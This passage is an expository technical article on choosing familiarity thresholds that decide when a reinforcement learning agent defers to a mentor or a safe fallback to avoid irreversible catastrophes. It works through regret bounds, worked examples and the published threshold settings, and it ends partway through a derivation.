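# Setting out-of-distribution thresholds for safe deferral in reinforcement learning

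## Background: agents whose mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting and observing the results. Most of its methods rely on trial and error, which works badly when a single error can end the whole task. In such settings, the agent needs a way to hand over decisions it is not ready to make. One common design scores how unfamiliar the current situation is and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the situation counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the ones the agent has learned from, and the agent defers by asking a supervisor or taking a default action that its designers assume to be safe. Otherwise, it acts on its own. The difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold.

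### Agent, environment and regret

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) motivates its work with the example of a robot that performs surgery while a doctor supervises. At each time step the robot observes a state, which consists of the position of its instruments, the patient's blood pressure and the camera image. A list of *n* numbers encodes the state, where *n* is the state dimension. The robot then chooses an action, such as cutting, cauterising or withdrawing, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the quality of the outcome. A policy assigns an action to every state. The horizon, *T*, is the number of decisions in the run.

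The usual model of such a run is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition function when it starts.

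Theorists grade a learning agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than some comparator. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) follows the common convention of comparing the agent with the best possible policy. Regret is then *T* times that policy's long-run average reward, minus the total reward the agent earned. Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the supervisor's expected total reward over *T* steps minus the agent's, where each runs separately from the same starting state. Because the runs are separate, if the robot kills the patient at step five, it is still compared for the remaining *T* − 5 steps with a doctor whose patient is alive.

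Here, a catastrophe is an error that nothing done later can repair. The term includes a fatal slip in surgery or a car crash as well as larger disasters.

### Why standard guarantees let an agent try everything

An agent without prior knowledge has to explore. Algorithms with proven regret bounds typically try every behaviour often enough to estimate its value, then settle on what worked. This is acceptable only if any single trial can do limited harm, which the theory assumes.

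The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent's choice in one round does not affect the situation it faces in the next. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that if rewards are bounded, one bad choice in a bandit problem loses at most a fixed amount of reward, which enough good rounds will make up for.

In an MDP, bounding the rewards isn't enough to limit the harm from a mistake, because a bad action can also leave the agent in a bad state. Some work therefore divides the run into episodes and returns the agent to the start after each one, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. Other work assumes that the MDP is "communicating", meaning that from any state, some policy reaches any other state in finite expected time. The diameter of the MDP is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair,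 and it limits how long recovering from a mistake can take in expectation. Boone calls the assumption fairly standard and lists nine earlier papers that make it. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explains that under this assumption it is "always possible to recover when taking a wrong action once". In the surgical MDP, no policy can bring a dead patient back to life, so the diameter is infinite and a regret bound that grows with the diameter gives no protection.

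*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* already raised this objection in 2012, observing that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration took place.

Grading an agent only from its current position also excuses catastrophes, though less visibly. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best still available to it. They note that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal from then on, since every policy does equally badly there. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers a similar measure, which counts a ruinous first choice as one wrong decision instead of a lifetime of lost reward, on the grounds that an agent shouldn't be blamed too much for a choice it lacked the information to get right. That seems a fair way to judge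 the agent, but it does little to help a patient harmed by the choice.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless its actual environment offers near-perfect reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it no longer has the means to destroy itself. The ordinary assumptions make this kind of exploration harmless, so an algorithm designed under them is not built to limit it when they fail.

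### Heaven or Hell

A small example, which Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", shows why a better exploration rule cannot solve the problem by itself. The agent begins in a state with two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it always receives 0. The agent can never leave either state. If the comparator goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, nearly the largest possible.

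The agent cannot tell the actions apart. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues this with a pair of environments that are identical except that the effects of the two actions are swapped. Both environments look the same before the first informative choice, so an algorithm must behave the same way in both, and in at least one of them its regret grows in proportion to *T*. Randomising does not help much. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that flips a fair coin has an expected regret of (*T* − 1)/2 whichever action is the good one. Kosoy calls a state like Hell a "trap", meaning that linear regret is unavoidable once the agent has reached it.

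With resets, the agent could easily solve this problem by trying one action, losing at most one episode to learn the answer. Without them, it learns the answer only after making the one decision that depended on it. Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but the same problem arises with any untried action whose effects are possibly permanent. The action might be very good, so the agent should not simply ignore it, but testing it could do irreversible harm. More computing power would not help, because nothing the agent has observed indicates what the action would do. Any guarantee has to rely on something besides the agent's own trials.

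### Asking a mentor and taking a fallback

One way to prevent irreversible mistakes is to give the agent prior knowledge of which actions are unsafe, and some research assumes that designers have done this. Kosoy objects that human knowledge of this sort tends to be complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise, which makes it attractive to let the agent consult a person as needed. This approach is called deferral, and it has two forms, which differ in what the agent learns.

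A mentor is a supervisor with a fixed policy who, when asked, shows the action they would take in the current state. In Heaven or Hell, one answer from a competent mentor tells the agent all it needs to know. In surgery, one answer covers much less, but the robot can store the state with the doctor's action and reuse that action later in states close enough to it, so each answer reduces the need for further questions. The mentor does not have to be optimal, but regret here measures the gap between agent and mentor, so low regret guarantees only that the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor.

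Liaw and Plaut argue that as the number of deployed systems grows, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor, and that even where help will eventually arrive, an agent may have to keep itself safe until then. They study an agent that has a fallback but no mentor. On each round, the agent either commits, by following an existing task policy, or abstains. When it abstains, it always receives a reward of 0 and does not learn what committing would have earned.

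For the surgical robot, abstaining might mean withdrawing its instruments and holding still, but this would teach it nothing about the incision it declined to make. In Heaven or Hell, a fallback keeps the agent out of both Hell and Heaven, so its regret against the best action still grows in proportion to *T*. An agent with only a fallback must learn by acting, so it needs a safe place to start. Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that the task policy is beneficial in the most familiar situation. They also assume that abstaining is always safe. This is true of some tasks but not of others, such as repairing an artery, where a robot cannot safely stop halfway.

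Whichever form deferral takes, a threshold that is too strict makes the agent over-defer, meaning it hands over decisions in states where acting would have been safe and better. A threshold that is too lax lets the agent act where acting is dangerous. For example, a surgical robot that tolerates no unfamiliarity asks the doctor at practically every step, since it almost never meets exactly the same state twice, and so it saves the doctor little work. A robot that tolerates any amount of unfamiliarity asks once or twice and then applies what it heard to every patient.

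Over-deferral wastes the doctor's time, while deferring too little may lead to a death. That difference alone would justify a very strict threshold. But an agent that never becomes self-sufficient has not achieved much, so Plaut and colleagues also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than *T*. An agent that defers to a fallback learns nothing from abstaining, so if it is wrongly cautious about some region of states, it may never find out.

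### How small the total risk must be

The average reward on a single trip or operation is a poor guide to safety over a long run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The safe route is also ahead in expected total points by the 23rd trip.

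The surgical robot's chance of completing a run without catastrophe is likewise the product of its chances of getting through each step safely. If every step carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Over 5,000 steps, it is below 1%.

This is why two standards for regret appear in the literature. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. This is the usual goal when the agent is collecting reward, and it allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Regret is subconstant if the total regret goes to zero as *T* grows. The table shows the chance of completing a run without catastrophe at various levels of risk per step.

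| Risk at each step | *T* = 100 | *T* = 10,000 | *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000, whatever the horizon | 90% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1/√*T* (total risk grows, but sublinearly) | under 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1/*T* (total risk stays constant) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/*T*^1.5 (total risk is subconstant) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the second row, the average risk per step goes to zero, but the agent is still almost certain to fail. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require subconstant regret for catastrophe. They treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and multiply the payoffs to get the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe. The gap between the mentor's overall probability and the agent's must go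 to zero as the horizon grows. This requirement becomes trivial if the mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The authors advise that it may be better to avoid applications without a mentor who is almost always safe.

Total risk must be smaller for runs with a longer planned length *T*, even though it never decreases within a run. A robot that will make a million decisions must take less total risk than one that will make ten thousand, so it must take far less risk at each step, starting with the first. Its settings, including the familiarity threshold, must therefore depend on *T*.

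An agent that does not ask at every step has to predict what the mentor would do, and the difficulty depends on which policies the mentor might be following. The VC dimension of a class of two-action policies is the size of the largest set of states on which those policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of wrong predictions that an adversary, choosing states one at a time, can force on even the best deterministic learner while some policy in the class still fits all the answers. The class of policies that operate only if one measurement exceeds some cutoff has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep presenting measurements ever closer to the unknown cutoff. Smoothness, written σ, prevents this by limiting how tightly the environment can concentrate the next state, so that no set of states is more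 than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution.

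## How an agent tests whether a state is familiar

Plaut and colleagues use separate parts of the agent to predict what the mentor would do and to decide whether to trust that prediction. A default learner, which can be any algorithm that would perform well if catastrophes were impossible, proposes an action in every state. A familiarity test then determines whether the agent takes that action or asks the mentor.

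### The procedure

The agent starts with an empty memory and a familiarity threshold, ε, which is the largest distance at which it will still act on its own. At each time step, the procedure (Algorithm 2 in the paper) runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state, and the default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its memory for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the distance to the nearest one.
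3. If this distance is greater than ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows, and stores the state together with that action.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

If the memory contains no state with the proposed action, the distance counts as infinite. The agent therefore always asks at the first step.

Suppose, for example, that each state is a number between 0 and 1, the two actions are "left" and "right", and ε = 0.1. The mentor goes left below 0.35 and right above it, but the agent is not given this rule. The table shows a possible run of five steps.

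| Step | State | Proposal | Distance to nearest stored state with that action | What the agent does | Mentor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | left | infinite | asks, stores (0.20, left) | left |
| 2 | 0.55 | left | 0.35 | asks, stores (0.55, right) | right |
| 3 | 0.27 | right | 0.28 | asks, stores (0.27, left) | left |
| 4 | 0.36 | left | 0.09 | goes left | right |
| 5 | 0.48 | right | 0.07 | goes right | right |

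At step 3, the agent is in state 0.27 and the memory contains (0.20, left) and (0.55, right). The learner proposes "right", and the nearest state where the mentor went right is 0.28 away, so the agent asks. If the learner had proposed "left", the distance would have been 0.07 and the agent would have acted. So 0.27 is familiar for one action and unfamiliar for the other. With a novelty score that ignored actions, the agent would have acted on either proposal, since 0.27 is close to 0.20. But the mentor's choice at 0.20 is evidence only that going left is safe nearby.

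At step 4, the agent makes a mistake. The state is 0.36, where the mentor would have gone right, but the proposal "left" passes the test because the mentor went left at 0.27. If the learner had correctly proposed "right", the agent would have asked, because the nearest state where the mentor had gone right was 0.19 away. The test only ensures that when the agent acts alone, it takes an action that the mentor chose in a nearby state, so a wrong proposal can still pass.

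The default learner also needs its own answers from the mentor to improve. In the version Plaut and colleagues analyse, it asks with the same small probability at every step. One suitable learner assigns a weight to each policy in a finite list of candidates, and proposes each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the candidates that would take it. When the mentor answers one of these random questions, the learner multiplies the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor by 1/*e* (about 0.37), then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

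The learner uses only the answers to its random questions, and the memory stores only the questions that the threshold triggers. This separation matters because the bound on the learner's wrong proposals relies on its questions being independent of the state. As a result, when a random question falls in a familiar state, the agent hears the mentor's answer but still takes the proposed action. This flaw is easy to fix by having the agent obey the mentor in such cases. Doing so would only remove mistakes, so the bounds below would still hold.

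### Local generalization

Reusing an old answer is safe only if the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at the current step if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Let π(*s*) be the mentor's action in state *s*. The assumption is that there is some constant *L* such that, for any two states *s* and *s*′,

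|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*s* − *s*′‖,

where ‖*s* − *s*′‖ is the distance between the states. The function μ may change from one step to the next, but the same *L* must work at every step.

Both terms on the left are chances of avoiding catastrophe in the current state, *s*. The first is for the mentor's action in *s*, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in *s*′. If *L* = 0.5, the mistake at step 4 of the example lowers the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

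The formula covers only actions that the mentor would take in some state. It doesn't limit the harm from an action the mentor would never take, such as cutting an artery for no reason. A familiar state is therefore not enough, and the agent must also match its proposed action to one in memory.

A more common assumption in learning theory is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a fixed action's payoff can change as the state changes. In their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor always picks the safest action, Lipschitz continuity with constant *L* implies local generalization with constant 2*L*. Suppose that *s* and *s*′ are a distance δ apart. The action π(*s*′) is at most *L*δ less safe in *s* than in *s*′. In *s*′ it is at least as safe as π(*s*), because the mentor chose it there. And π(*s*) is at most *L*δ less safe in *s*′ than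 in *s*. Together, these bounds show that π(*s*′) is at most 2*L*δ less safe than π(*s*) in *s*. Intuitively, a good mentor switches between actions at about the point where they are equally safe, so the wrong choice near that point does little harm.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. The same paper considers an extreme case in which the mentor's action is perfectly safe and any other action causes a catastrophe. In this case, no agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than *T* can reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite VC dimension and the environment cannot concentrate the states. The proof divides the possible states into many more sections than the agent has questions, so the agent can ask in only a small fraction of them.

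### What the encoding has to capture

Whether local generalization holds depends on how the numbers in a state represent the situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the spots are otherwise similar, for example in density and location, they probably carry similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other.

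But suppose the risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm. Say, for example, that ignoring a spot is 99.9% safe up to 3 mm and 90% safe above it, while a biopsy is always 99.9% safe. A doctor who ignores a 3 mm spot would then order a biopsy for a 3.1 mm spot. Ignoring the larger spot too would lower safety by 9.9 percentage points over a distance of 0.1 mm, so *L* would have to be at least 0.99 per millimetre. At 3.01 mm the loss is the same but the distance is ten times smaller, so *L* would have to be at least 9.9 per millimetre. No finite *L* works for every size above 3 mm.

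The authors respond that such an encoding is naive. If the two spots differ so much in risk, they are not similar, and a better encoding would place them far apart. This is reasonable, but it makes the assumption hard to test, since one can blame any failure on the encoding. In practice, the assumption requires that states which look close to the agent never differ sharply in which actions are dangerous. Someone has to know enough about the task to judge whether that is true.

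The agent does not need to know *L*, and it uses the encoding only to find the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state with a given action. It could therefore get this distance from another source without constructing the encoding. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an OOD detector's score could serve as this distance, and say that it is enough for *some* encoding satisfying local generalization to exist.

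*L* still matters even though the agent doesn't need to know it. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives no useful information about states more than 1/*L* apart. If *L* = 20, that distance is 0.05, so ε = 0.1 gives no protection, and the agent cannot detect this.

### How much a mistake can cost

Suppose the agent takes a proposed action *a* in state *s*. Because *a* passed the test, the memory contains a state *s*′ within distance ε of *s* in which the mentor chose *a*. The action *a* is therefore π(*s*′), and by local generalization, taking it in *s* is at most *L*ε worse than taking the mentor's action for *s*. If *a* is also what the mentor would do in *s*, there is no loss. The agent also loses nothing when the threshold makes it ask the mentor, because it then does what the mentor shows.

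The agent's total loss over the run, compared with the mentor's actions in the same states, is therefore at most *L*ε times the number of wrong proposals. That number includes wrong proposals that the test catches, so the bound can exceed the actual loss. In the example, the learner was wrong at steps 2, 3 and 4, but only step 4 caused any loss.

This total also limits the gap between the mentor's and the agent's overall probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. The earlier paper shows that if the mentor does at least as well as the agent at every step, the overall gap is at most the sum of the gaps at individual steps. For example, if the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe at each of two steps and the agent has a 95% chance at each, the overall gap is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, slightly less than the sum of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

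The threshold limits how bad a mistake can be, and the learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The agent needs both, because without the threshold even a learner that is usually right could make a single fatal mistake. If the learner never improved, the agent could still incur a small loss at every step despite the threshold.

The threshold may need to be very strict. With *L* = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each mistake can add 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so ten mistakes could add as much as 50 points. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the limit for ten mistakes to half a percentage point, but the agent then has to ask for help much more often.

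### How many questions the threshold triggers

The agent can ask in two states within ε of each other. Plaut and colleagues describe as "tempting" but wrong the argument that the first answer would make the second state familiar, which would limit the number of questions to the number of points that fit in the state space at a spacing of more than ε.

Questions can be close together even when the mentor gives the same answer. In the example, the agent asked at 0.20 and again at 0.27, and the answer was "left" both times. It asked the second time because the learner had wrongly proposed "right", and the nearby stored answer, "left", did not support that proposal. Questions can also be close together when the mentor's answers differ. If the learner had correctly proposed "right" at 0.36, the agent would have asked and stored (0.36, right), which is 0.09 from (0.27, left).

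Plaut and colleagues therefore count the questions in two groups. One group contains the questions for which the learner's proposal was wrong. Its size can't exceed the total number of wrong proposals, which the learner's own guarantee limits.

For the remaining questions, the proposal was right. Suppose the learner proposed "left" in two different states, and each time the threshold triggered a question and the mentor answered "left". These two states must be more than ε apart. When the agent reached the second, the first was already in memory with the answer "left", so if the two had been within ε of each other, the proposal would have passed the test and the threshold would not have triggered a question. The same holds for every action, so the number of such questions per action is at most the number of points that fit in the space with every pair more than ε apart.

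At most 10 points on the line from 0 to 1 can all be more than 0.1 apart. With two actions, the threshold can trigger at most 20 questions, however long the run lasts, not counting those where the learner's proposal was wrong. With ε = 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit is 2,000. Neither limit includes the questions the learner asks at random.

In *n* dimensions, the limit grows roughly in proportion to (*D*/ε)^*n*, where *D* is the largest distance between any two states that the agent meets. Halving ε doubles the limit when a state is a single number, but multiplies it by 64 when a state has six coordinates. In any number of dimensions, it only halves the harm from a mistake. A threshold that is practical for a simple task may therefore be unworkable for a robot that sees through a camera.

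### The break-even distance for a single decision

A simpler way to set the threshold would be to compare the losses from acting and deferring one decision at a time. Suppose that deferring causes a loss of *c*, measured in the same units as mistakes, and that acting at distance δ from the nearest relevant state causes a loss of up to *L*δ. In the worst case, acting is better than deferring if *L*δ < *c*, so the break-even distance is *c*/*L*. With *L* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.02, it is 0.04.

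The same calculation applies to an agent that has a fallback but no mentor. Liaw and Plaut's proofs use a case where committing earns 1 − *L*δ at distance δ from the most familiar situation, while abstaining always earns 0. An agent that knew these rewards would commit up to a distance of 1/*L*. This is the rule above with *c* = 1, because abstaining in a fully familiar situation gives up a reward of 1.

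The rule is sensible for a single decision but has several problems over a long run. One is that it does not account for what the agent learns by asking. A mentor's answer can make many later states familiar, so asking may be worthwhile even when the immediate risk is less than *c*.

Another problem is that *c*/*L* does not shrink as the horizon grows, so each mistake can raise the risk of catastrophe by as much as *c*, however long the run is. If *c* = 0.001, 200 mistakes could raise it by 20 percentage points.

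The rule also treats a mistake as if it affected only the current step, whereas a catastrophe loses all the reward the agent would have received afterwards. Multiplying the loss from a mistake by *T* would account for this, but the resulting break-even distance, *c*/(*LT*), is too small. With the numbers above and *T* = 10,000, it is 0.000004. At that spacing, 250,000 points fit on the line from 0 to 1 for each action, so the limit on questions would far exceed the number of steps and the agent might never become self-sufficient. The correction is too strict because it treats every decision as though a mistake were certain, when the learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead set the threshold to *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)), which is 0.01 in this case.

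Finally, a designer who uses the break-even rule has to know *L* and decide how much catastrophic risk is worth accepting to save a given amount of the mentor's time. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by treating regret and the number of questions as separate objectives. They note that one could combine the two, but that it is unclear how to weight them against each other.

### The need for exact distances

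The most serious objection to the procedure is that it assumes the agent can measure distances perfectly in an encoding where local generalization holds. An agent that could do this would already have solved much of the problem of recognising unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the assumption to requiring a perfect OOD detector, which they say "remains a major open problem". They also argue that detecting unfamiliar states is more tractable than constructing a suitable encoding in full. That seems right, but real detectors make errors, and the proofs do not allow for any.

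Small errors in measuring distance weaken the guarantee but do not eliminate it. If every measured distance is within *e* of the true distance, a state that passes the test may be as far as ε + *e* from the stored one, so a mistake can add up to *L*(ε + *e*) to the risk of catastrophe. Making ε smaller does not reduce the *Le* part of this bound. If *L* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02, each mistake can still add one percentage point to the risk, even with ε close to zero. The argument that the number of questions is limited also fails once ε is smaller than *e*, because the agent may then keep asking in states that are practically identical.

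Large errors are worse, especially when a detector classifies an unfamiliar state as familiar. The agent may then take an action that the mentor has never chosen anywhere nearby, and *L*ε no longer limits the harm. The opposite error only leads the agent to ask an unnecessary question. An encoding that misses the jump in risk at 3 mm has much the same effect as classifying an unfamiliar state as familiar, since it makes a dangerous spot look like a harmless one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future work could use a more realistic model of OOD detection or a less strict version of local generalization.

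## Choosing the threshold when a mentor can be asked

A stricter threshold makes each mistake less harmful but sends more decisions to the mentor. How strict it should be depends on how often the default learner proposes the wrong action. The learner improves only through the questions it asks at random, so the designer has to choose the threshold ε together with *k*, the expected number of random questions over the whole run. The results below assume exact distances.

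### Bounds for any threshold

In the journal version of their later paper, which appeared in 2026, Plaut and colleagues prove bounds that hold for any choice of ε and *k* (Theorem 5). Let *R* be an upper limit on the expected number of steps at which the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. Catastrophe regret is the expected sum, over all steps, of the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe. It satisfies

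regret ≤ *L*ε*R*.

The expected number of questions is of order

*k* + *R* + |*A*| · *D*^*n*/ε^*n*,

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *D* is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. If *D* varies from run to run, the bound uses the average of *D*^*n*. "Of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on *T*, *k* or ε.

Both bounds follow from the counting arguments in the previous section. In the second bound, *k* is the number of random questions, *R* limits the number of questions triggered by the threshold after wrong proposals, and the last term limits the number triggered after correct ones.

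Halving ε halves the regret bound. Doubling *k* roughly halves it too, because a learner that asks more often makes fewer mistakes. Doubling *k* doubles the number of random questions, while halving ε multiplies the limit on threshold questions by 2^*n*. When states have many coordinates, raising *k* therefore usually takes fewer questions than tightening the threshold.

The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, so its behaviour does not depend on μ, the function that gives the chances of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues point out that the bounds therefore hold for every suitable μ at once. For the surgical robot, the same settings limit the added risks of a fatal bleed and a fatal infection, provided that local generalization holds for each. The designer doesn't have to specify either danger in advance.

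### How random questions limit the learner's mistakes

To use these bounds, the designer needs a value for *R*. Learning theory has good algorithms for an easier problem, in which the learner is told the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues use an idea from earlier work on learning with few labels to convert such an algorithm into one that asks only sometimes. At each step, the learner asks with probability *k*/*T*, regardless of the state, and it learns only from the steps at which it asked.

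On the steps where it asks, the learner is in the easier situation, in a run of about *k* steps. Suppose the original algorithm makes at most *R*₀ wrong proposals in a run of that length. Because the decision to ask is independent of the state and the proposal, the steps where the learner asks contain, on average, a fraction *k*/*T* of all its wrong proposals. The whole run therefore contains at most (*T*/*k*) · *R*₀ wrong proposals in expectation. For example, if *T* = 10,000, *k* = 1,000 and *R*₀ = 20, the learner makes at most 200 wrong proposals overall in expectation.

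This argument would fail if the learner asked only about states that looked difficult, because its mistakes in those states would not be representative. It would also fail if the learner heard the answer before making its proposal.

The remaining step is to find *R*₀. The learner from the previous section keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list of candidates. Plaut and colleagues choose the list so that, for every policy the mentor might be following, some candidate disagrees with it on at most a fraction 1/*T* of states under the baseline distribution. If the class of possible policies has VC dimension *d*, a list of at most (41*T*)^*d* candidates is enough.

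Actual states may be more concentrated than the baseline distribution, but by at most a factor of 1/σ. The mentor's closest match is therefore wrong with probability at most 1/(σ*T*) at each step, or about 1/σ times over *T* steps. A standard result limits the learner's expected mistakes to about 1.58 times the sum of the best candidate's mistakes and the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. Intuitively, the learner is likely to be wrong only when candidates with much of the total weight are wrong, and those candidates then lose most of their weight. This can't happen many times before the good candidates dominate. The result is

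*R*₀ ≤ 1.58 · (*d* ln(41*T*) + 1/σ).

For the learner that asks at random, Plaut and colleagues state the bound as

*R* of order (*T*/*k*)(*d* log *k* + 1/σ).

If the class instead has finite Littlestone dimension *d*, some learner has *R*₀ ≤ *d* by definition, so *R* is at most (*T*/*k*) · *d* without assuming smoothness.

These results apply when the agent has two actions. With more actions, the agent can run a separate copy of the learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. The limits on mistakes and questions then add up across the copies.

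All of this assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to the class the learner considers. Without that assumption, typical bounds for a learner that hears every answer grow like √*T* instead of log *T*. Plaut and colleagues say that such bounds would be too weak for their final result, which a short calculation confirms. With *R*₀ of order √*k*, the regret bound would be of order *L*ε*T*/√*k*. Keeping the number of questions sublinear requires *k* to grow more slowly than *T*, and 1/ε to grow more slowly than *T*^(1/*n*). The regret bound then cannot shrink to zero for *n* = 2 or more, whatever the settings, so the method would work only for states with a single coordinate.

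The assumption is hard to meet, because nobody has a complete list of the policies a surgeon might follow. A larger class is more likely to include the right one, but it also has a larger *d*, and the list of candidates soon becomes too long to be practical as *d* grows. For a million steps, it may need about 41 million candidates when *d* = 1 and about 10^38 when *d* = 5. The authors acknowledge that computing the list takes a lot of computation and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

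### The published settings

Plaut and colleagues choose

ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)).

With this *k*, the ratio *T*/*k* is *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)), so the number of wrong proposals grows slowly with the horizon. Multiplying it by ε gives

*T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) · *T*^(−2/(2*n*+2)) = *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)).

The full regret bound is of order *L* · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* log *T* + 1/σ), which goes to zero as *T* grows. The limit on threshold questions grows as *T*^(*n*/(*n*+1)), more slowly than *k*, so the total number of questions is of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* + 1/σ + *D*^*n*). This total is sublinear in *T*, which means the agent eventually acts on its own at nearly every step.

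The table shows these expressions for a run of a million decisions. It omits all constants and logarithms, as well as *L*, *d*, σ and *D*.

| State dimension *n* | Threshold ε | Questions, *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) | Share of steps | Regret factor, *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 31,600 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 534,000 | 53% | 0.53 |

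The threshold gets looser as the dimension rises, even though familiarity is harder to establish in a large space. Covering a large space at a given spacing takes far more answers from the mentor, so a strict threshold would send almost every decision to the mentor. The looser threshold avoids this but increases the regret factor.

The last two columns always match, because the share of steps with a question is also *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Reducing both tenfold takes a run 10^(2*n*+2) times as long, which is 10,000 times for *n* = 1 and a trillion times for *n* = 5. With 100 coordinates, which is few for a robot with a camera, the formula implies that the agent asks at 93% of the steps in a million-step run. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover the space. They suggest that an initial set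 of recorded data could remove the need for many of these questions.

The omitted factors matter a great deal at realistic horizons. In the simplest case, with states between 0 and 1, two actions, *d* = 1, σ = 1 and *L* = 0.5, the learner makes at most about 930 wrong proposals over a million steps. Each can add at most 0.5 × 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 46 percentage points. The real figure may be far lower, but a hospital could not rely on this limit. At a billion steps, the limit falls to about 11 points.

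The constants in the limit on questions are also large in higher dimensions. The proof fits a ball around all the visited states and compares volumes, which gives a constant of about 27 per action for *n* = 5 and about 1,100 for *n* = 10. With *n* = 5, *D* = 1 and two actions, the limit on threshold questions for a million-step run is 5.4 million, more than five times the number of steps. This limit is correct, but it does not rule out a question at every step. The table is therefore more useful for seeing how the settings should scale than for predicting the mentor's workload.

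The threshold is also in the units of the state space, which the formula doesn't account for. If the surgical robot records its instruments' positions in metres, ε = 0.01 is a centimetre, but if it uses millimetres, the same value is a hundredth of a millimetre. The guarantee holds in both cases, because changing the units also changes *L* and *D*, but the robot would behave very differently. A sensible fix is to rescale the coordinates so that *D* is about 1, if the designer can estimate beforehand how widely the states will vary.

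Rescaling does not remove the dependence on *L*. In the previous section's example, where *L* = 20, a threshold of 0.1 gave no protection. With *n* = 5, the published setting is 0.1 for a million steps, and it drops below 1/*L* only when the run is longer than 20^6 (64 million) steps. A designer who doesn't know *L* cannot tell whether a run is long enough.

### The trade-off between questions and risk

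The following calculation from Theorem 5 shows what settings other than the published ones would achieve. Plaut and colleagues do not present it, and it again leaves out constants and logarithms.

Let ε = *T*^(−*a*) and *k* = *T*^*b*. The number of wrong proposals is then about *T*^(1−*b*), so regret scales as

*T*^(1−*a*−*b*),

and the number of questions scales as

*T*^max(*b*, *an*).

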